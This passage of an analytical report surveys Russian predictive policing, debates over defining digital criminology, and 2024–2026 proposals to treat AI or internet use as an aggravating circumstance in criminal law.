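| Moscow face recognition | Finds wanted people | In use by 2023 | Counts of arrests and solved crimes |
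| Investigative Committee software | Links serial crimes, profiles unknown offenders | In testing in 2023 | Accuracy claims from the agency |
| FORVER | Ranks theories about who committed a murder | Developed; extent of use unclear | Zhuzhlov gives no results |
| Interior ministry system for similar crimes | Links cases | Ministry expected results in 2023 | None reported |
| Transport neural networks | Assess places and passengers | Proposed in 2025 | None |

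The Moscow map is the clearest Russian case of forecasting where crime will happen. Gubko and colleagues write that, according to official data, measures based on it cut crime in the city by 23 per cent in ten months, and that the monitored areas did better than the city as a whole. This is weak evidence that the measures worked, because if officials chose those areas for their unusually high crime, it would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. A fair test would be to apply the measures in areas chosen at random from a list of equally bad ones and compare them with the rest of the list.

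Face recognition is used on a much larger scale, with more than 178,000 cameras connected in Moscow alone. According to its developer, NtechLab, the interior ministry credited the system with solving 3,249 crimes in the capital from the beginning of 2019. But its accuracy dropped from 93 per cent on a database of 10,000 images to 73 per cent on a million, and in 2020 police in the Moscow metro detained a man after it wrongly matched him to a wanted person.

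Banks may be better placed than the police to use prediction against digital crime. A bank can usually find out from the customer whether a suspicious payment was genuine and correct its model, while the police seldom get such a quick answer. Sberbank, the largest Russian bank, said that its anti-fraud system saved customers more than 32 billion roubles in 2018, though this is the bank's own figure.

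Evidence for 2025 and 2026 is thinner but suggests continuity. Zhuzhlov wrote in late 2025 that face and image recognition was the kind of AI most widely used in practice to prevent crime. Zlokazov and Sarkhoshyan listed the crime map and the Sfera face recognition system among the tools already producing good results, but gave no figures. According to Medvedeva's *"Could Be Used"* (2026), the lawyer Ivan Solovyov was still discussing in October 2026 what AI could do for investigators, such as generating a likeness of an offender or forecasting his next actions. None of this shows that Russian police routinely score individuals for their risk of committing a crime.

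The law also required little proof before the police adopted such tools. As of 2023, Gubko and colleagues found no legislation on predictive policing, and certification was compulsory only for software that protects state secrets. People wrongly penalised by an automated system found the decision extremely difficult to challenge because outside experts had no access to the system.

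## The book's standing in Russian criminology and criminal law

Russian scholars who cite Ovchinsky's textbook mostly take an example or a single observation from it. The exception is Yuri Komlev, a sociologist at the interior ministry's law institute in Kazan, who credits Ovchinsky with founding digital criminology in Russia. In criminal law, lawyers mainly dispute whether using technology makes a crime worse, and several of them do not cite the book.

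### Who cites the book, and for what

Gracheva and colleagues cite the book for two cases, the stolen payment cards and the hospital murder, but their proposals for the criminal code do not depend on either. Rashitkhanov endorses Ovchinsky's point about open-source AI but rejects his larger claim that technology creates new kinds of crime. Citation counts alone would therefore overstate support for the book's argument.

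Komlev goes much further, writing that Ovchinsky has contributed more than anyone else to Russian digital criminology and was the first to justify and structure it as an independent science. He adds that Ovchinsky analysed cybercrime, cyberterrorism and cyberextremism and proposed ways to prevent them, including "digital social control", the use of technology to make people follow the rules. The textbook is the only work by Ovchinsky in Komlev's references, so Komlev is probably describing its contents.

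But Komlev gives no page numbers and does not explain how Ovchinsky justified the new science. The claim to be first is also narrow. Stratton, Powell and Cameron, whom Komlev cites, published an article called "Towards a 'Digital Criminology'" in 2017. In Russia, Maksimov, Vasin and Utarov published an article on digital criminology in 2018, the same year as the textbook. Komlev praises Ovchinsky's book more than he uses it, and he takes his example of how to do such research from two British criminologists, Williams and Burnap.

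None of these works is a review, which would have to set out the book's argument and judge it. Komlev gives the book only two sentences.

Evgeny Russkevich, who has written on digital crime for years, does not list the book in his articles of 2021, 2022 and 2025. Ilya Mosechkin does not list it either in his long argument for new AI offences, published in December 2025. Both write about the wording of the criminal code, for which statutes and court decisions are more useful than a criminology textbook, so the omission does not mean that they reject Ovchinsky's ideas.

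The evidence from teaching is mixed. Romanova's syllabus in Vladivostok includes the book in a general course on criminological theory, but TUSUR leaves it out of a course on digital criminology. The main text for the TUSUR course is the interior ministry academy's 2021 study guide, by Ishchuk, Pinkevich and Smolyaninov, and the further reading is two articles, one on profiling unknown offenders and one on the victims of online extortion. All three texts are free online, which suits a course taught partly at a distance. One course is not enough evidence that universities in general prefer the ministry's guide.

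### Rival definitions of the field

Scholars also disagree about what digital criminology is. A student might gamble online, fall into debt and sell his bank card to fraudsters, who use it to collect stolen money.

Komlev proposes a "digital deviantology", a sociological science of rule-breaking online, whether or not it is criminal. It would cover cybercrime, which criminal law forbids, as well as gambling addiction, dependence on social networks and escape from reality. Researchers would question people over the internet, because drug users and extremists often refuse to talk face to face. They would combine the answers with large data sets.

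This approach could show how a lawful habit leads to an offence. Its weakness is that deviance has no clear boundary. Komlev lists escapism alongside online drug dealing, and he wants the research to support digital social control, which could lead the police to watch people who have broken no law.

Orlov and Nesterova, in *Development Of Criminological Law In The Context Of Digitalization*, would ask which rules allow the state to step in before the student sells his card. They use "criminological law" for the rules on preventing crime, drawn from several branches of law, and they want digital criminology to become a sub-branch of it. Their main example is a 2011 law under which a court can ban a released prisoner from certain places or make him report to the police up to four times a month.

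That example isn't digital, and Orlov and Nesterova name no digital rule. An online equivalent might be a court order limiting how many bank cards a convicted fraudster can hold. Orlov and Nesterova also treat criminological law as a science and a university subject, so it is often hard to tell whether they mean the rules or research about them. Komlev clearly treats digital criminology as research and groups it with sociology.

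Kaufmann and Lomell would also examine the gambling site, the bank's system for spotting suspicious payments and the software police use. In *An introduction to digital criminology*, which opens a 2025 handbook, they study how digital technology changes every part of criminology, including policing, courts and prisons. They distinguish this from cybercrime research, which in their view leaves out offline offences. They also include harmful behaviour that the law does not yet treat as a crime.

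Kaufmann and Lomell stress continuity. European states began to publish crime statistics on a large scale between 1820 and 1840, and researchers in Chicago marked delinquency on maps with pins long before software mapped crime hot spots. They accept that computers have brought real changes in speed, storage and surveillance, but they reject sweeping talk of digital "ages" and "worlds", an objection that presumably applies to Ovchinsky's title too.

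Kaufmann and Lomell disagree most sharply with Komlev about surveillance. Komlev expects algorithms to save police resources by predicting when and where cybercrimes will happen. They want criminologists to investigate such systems, because private companies often own them, keep their workings secret and build in bias. Patrols that keep returning to the same district are one such problem.

Kaufmann and Lomell's definition also has a drawback. Most crimes now leave some digital trace, so a field this broad could include almost all of criminology. They seem content with that, since they present digitalisation as affecting the whole discipline. If they are right, criminologists have little need for the independent science that Komlev says Ovchinsky founded.

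### Russkevich on crisis and public danger

Russian lawyers justify punishment by an act's *public danger*, the harm it does or threatens to do to society. A more dangerous way of committing an offence can justify a heavier penalty. Lawyers disagree about whether using the internet or AI makes an offence more dangerous in this sense.

In 2021 Russkevich argued that technology had put criminal law in crisis, and gave examples of harm that the criminal code handles badly. Someone can run a social network page in another person's name, or put that person's face into a compromising video. An online game player can lose virtual goods bought with real money. When a driverless car causes an accident, there is no driver to hold responsible. Russkevich also blamed police and judges who fail to see that old articles of the code can apply to digital acts.

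Yet he wrote in the same article that a new digital method does not in itself make a crime more dangerous. The two claims are compatible because the crisis is in the state's ability to respond to crime, while a crime's public danger depends on how much harm it does.

Russkevich would allow heavier penalties for using technology only if two conditions hold:

- international law requires them;
- the method has become widespread and has significantly affected the rights and interests that the law protects.

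The second condition is sensible, but the first is harder to defend because a country may have good evidence of extra harm before any treaty deals with it. He also opposes "digital twins", new offences that repeat old ones with a computer added. Such offences would make prosecutors choose between two overlapping articles for the same act.

Defendants can also cite AI to argue for a lighter sentence, as two drug cases show. Russkevich, Dmitrenko and Kadnikov (2022), in *Crisis and Palingenesis (Rebirth) of Criminal Law*, describe the appeals, which Russian courts decided in March 2021. In Bashkortostan, a woman had been convicted of acting in a group, which carries a heavier penalty. She argued that she had dealt only with a chatbot, which had hired her and instructed her to hide and photograph packages of drugs. In Zabaykalsky Krai, a man argued that his online contact, "Priestess Isida",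 was also a program. Both defendants lost, and in the second case the judges held that the contact was a real person, although investigators had never identified that person.

Russkevich and colleagues think the defendants raised a fair question. Accomplices must share an understanding, and it is doubtful that someone can share one with a chatbot's unseen programmer.

### The trouble with internet penalties

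By 2025 Russkevich had become more sceptical about the crisis. In *Digitalization of Criminal Legislation*, published in the journal of Kutafin University, where he is now a professor, he writes that law normally lags behind technology and that this alone does not prove a deep crisis. He now puts much of the blame on the legislature, which keeps adding "using the internet" to criminal law articles.

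Like Rashitkhanov, he argues that the existing criminal code covers most digital offences. Even killing someone by hacking a medical implant would be murder under Article 105. By the same reasoning, the killing with a hacked drip in Ovchinsky's book was also murder.

Russkevich gives several examples of what goes wrong when legislators add digital rules without a clear reason:

- **Personal data.** In November 2024 a law created a separate offence for misusing personal data in computer form. Disclosing someone's details in a telephone call falls under one article, and sending them by messenger falls under another. An unwanted caller who reads a name and number from a screen may now be committing a crime, but one who reads them from paper is not.
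- **Violence shown in public.** In August 2024 another law raised the penalties for violent crimes that offenders display publicly, including online. Courts may now have to decide whether such a murder is complete if the upload fails, and whether the person filming it counts as one of the killers.
- **Rare animals.** The article on illegal dealing in protected species lists both "using the internet" and "public display on the internet". The duplication arose from two separate bills.

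He accepts digital penalties for trade in prohibited goods and for propaganda that encourages crime, because he thinks these crimes are more dangerous online. Like Gracheva and colleagues, he also wants the law on extortion to cover criminals who lock a victim's files and demand money. For most other digital crime, he would rather have security standards for businesses and an end to the police shortage.

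His examples show that the new rules are badly drafted, but not how often courts run into these problems. He also says, without giving figures, that digital crime replaces physical crime rather than adding to the total. If it does add to the total, the case for tougher measures is stronger, though not necessarily the case for longer sentences.

### The 2026 proposals

In 2026 officials moved in the opposite direction, mainly proposing new aggravating circumstances, facts that raise the punishment without creating a new offence. Article 63 of the criminal code lists general circumstances, which apply to any crime and affect the sentence within the existing limits. The legislature can also add a "qualifying feature" with a higher range of penalties to a single article.

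| Proposal | What would change | Reason given | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigative Committee | Any use of information and communication technology, including AI, would aggravate any crime | The code has no general rule of this kind | Bill drafted by July 2026 |
| Interior ministry | AI use would aggravate slander, illegal access to data and the creation of malware | The consequences may be more serious | Ministry drafting bills in September 2026 |
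| Ekaterina Torkunova, MGIMO | Crimes using AI would become a separate offence | AI is a "super-effective" instrument of crime | Academic proposal, November 2026 |

In June, the Investigative Committee called for a change to Article 63, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Investigative Committee Proposes Treating AI Use in a Crime as an Aggravating Factor* (2026). By late July it had a bill. BFM.ru's *VPN and Neural Networks to Become an Aggravating Circumstance* (2026) quotes the key phrase, "using information and communication technologies, including artificial intelligence technologies". This wording would also cover the use of a VPN, a service that hides a user's location.

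The committee's chairman, Alexander Bastrykin, argued that criminals can use such technology even to commit murder or drive someone to suicide, and that a general rule would help prevent crime, according to Vesti's *Bastrykin Proposes Tougher Punishment for Crimes Using AI* (2026). Moskva 24's *Bastrykin Backs Heavier Sentences for Crimes with AI and VPN* (2026) adds that the change would let the authorities cover all such acts.

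The one real advantage of a general rule is that the legislature would no longer need to amend dozens of articles separately, but the rule would cover far too much. If two men each cheated a pensioner out of the same sum, one on her doorstep and the other through a messaging app, the second would face a heavier sentence for the same loss. According to Life.ru's *A Neural Network Will Sign the Sentence* (2026), Duma deputy Alexander Tolmachev said that nobody would face punishment merely for using AI. That is true, but the second man has committed a crime and would get extra punishment for using an ordinary tool.

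The effect could be large even though Article 63 leaves the maximum sentence unchanged. Under the current code, an offender who turns himself in or actively helps investigators can normally receive at most two thirds of the maximum prison term, but only if there are no aggravating circumstances. If using a messenger counted as one, his limit for a crime with a six-year maximum could rise from four years to six.

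It is also doubtful that longer sentences would prevent much crime. The lawyer Andrei Knyazev told Vesti, in *Expert Says Recognising AI as an Aggravating Circumstance Will Reduce Crime* (2026), that the change would "probably" help. He thought specialised police units would help more, and noted that many offenders are abroad.

The interior ministry has a narrower plan, to make the use of AI an aggravating circumstance in slander. Sergei Kalinin, a senior official in its department for digital crime, announced it in September, according to Lenta.ru's *Interior Ministry Proposes Making AI Use an Aggravating Circumstance in Slander* (2026). The ministry was preparing the bills with the justice ministry, 7 Dnei reported in *Interior Ministry Proposes Counting AI as Aggravating in Slander* (2026). 7 Dnei gives its own explanation for the plan, that AI may make the consequences more serious.

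For slander, that reason is plausible in some cases. A convincing fake video can do more damage than a false rumour, but someone who asks a chatbot to correct the grammar of a libellous post does no extra harm. Senator Artem Sheikin suggested a better test in Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Senator Sheikin Assesses the Idea of Making AI Use an Aggravating Factor in Slander* (2026). He would treat the deliberate use of AI to increase the scale of a crime as an aggravating factor, and wants the law to state the conditions precisely. This is close to Russkevich's view because it ties the penalty to harm. The legislature could also leave the decision to the judge, as the code already does with drunkenness.

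Torkunova wants a separate offence that would cover serious crimes as well as fraud with deepfakes. According to RAPSI, she also asked who should be held responsible for a crime committed with a self-learning algorithm: the developer, the user or whoever controls it. A separate offence would not settle that question by itself. If it covered every crime that involves AI, it would also create the digital twins that Russkevich warns against.

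In *Social Conditionality of the Criminal-Law Protection of Relations Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Mosechkin makes a stronger case for new offences. He argues that the code does not fully cover attacks that feed misleading inputs to an AI model or sabotage its training. He would also punish people who create AI for criminal purposes or cause grave consequences through faulty development or training of a system. These proposals address possible gaps in the law, so they are easier to defend than a penalty for using AI in an offence the code already covers. Mosechkin also supports such penalties, partly on the basis of opinion polls. Polls can show that the public wants protection from AI, but not that a particular use of it makes a crime more harmful.

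In July Vesti reported in a headline that the Investigative Committee's proposal could become law in the autumn. It is unclear whether the bill had reached the Duma by the end of November. On 25 November Torkunova invited lawyers to discuss whether AI use should be an aggravating circumstance or a separate offence, which suggests that the matter was still unsettled.

It is also unclear whether Ovchinsky has commented on any of the three proposals. Bastrykin's remark about murder recalls the hospital killing in the textbook, but the similarity is not evidence that he took the idea from the book. Russkevich uses a very similar example to argue that the existing law is enough. Ovchinsky's earlier work as an adviser to the interior minister also does not show that he had any part in the ministry's plan.
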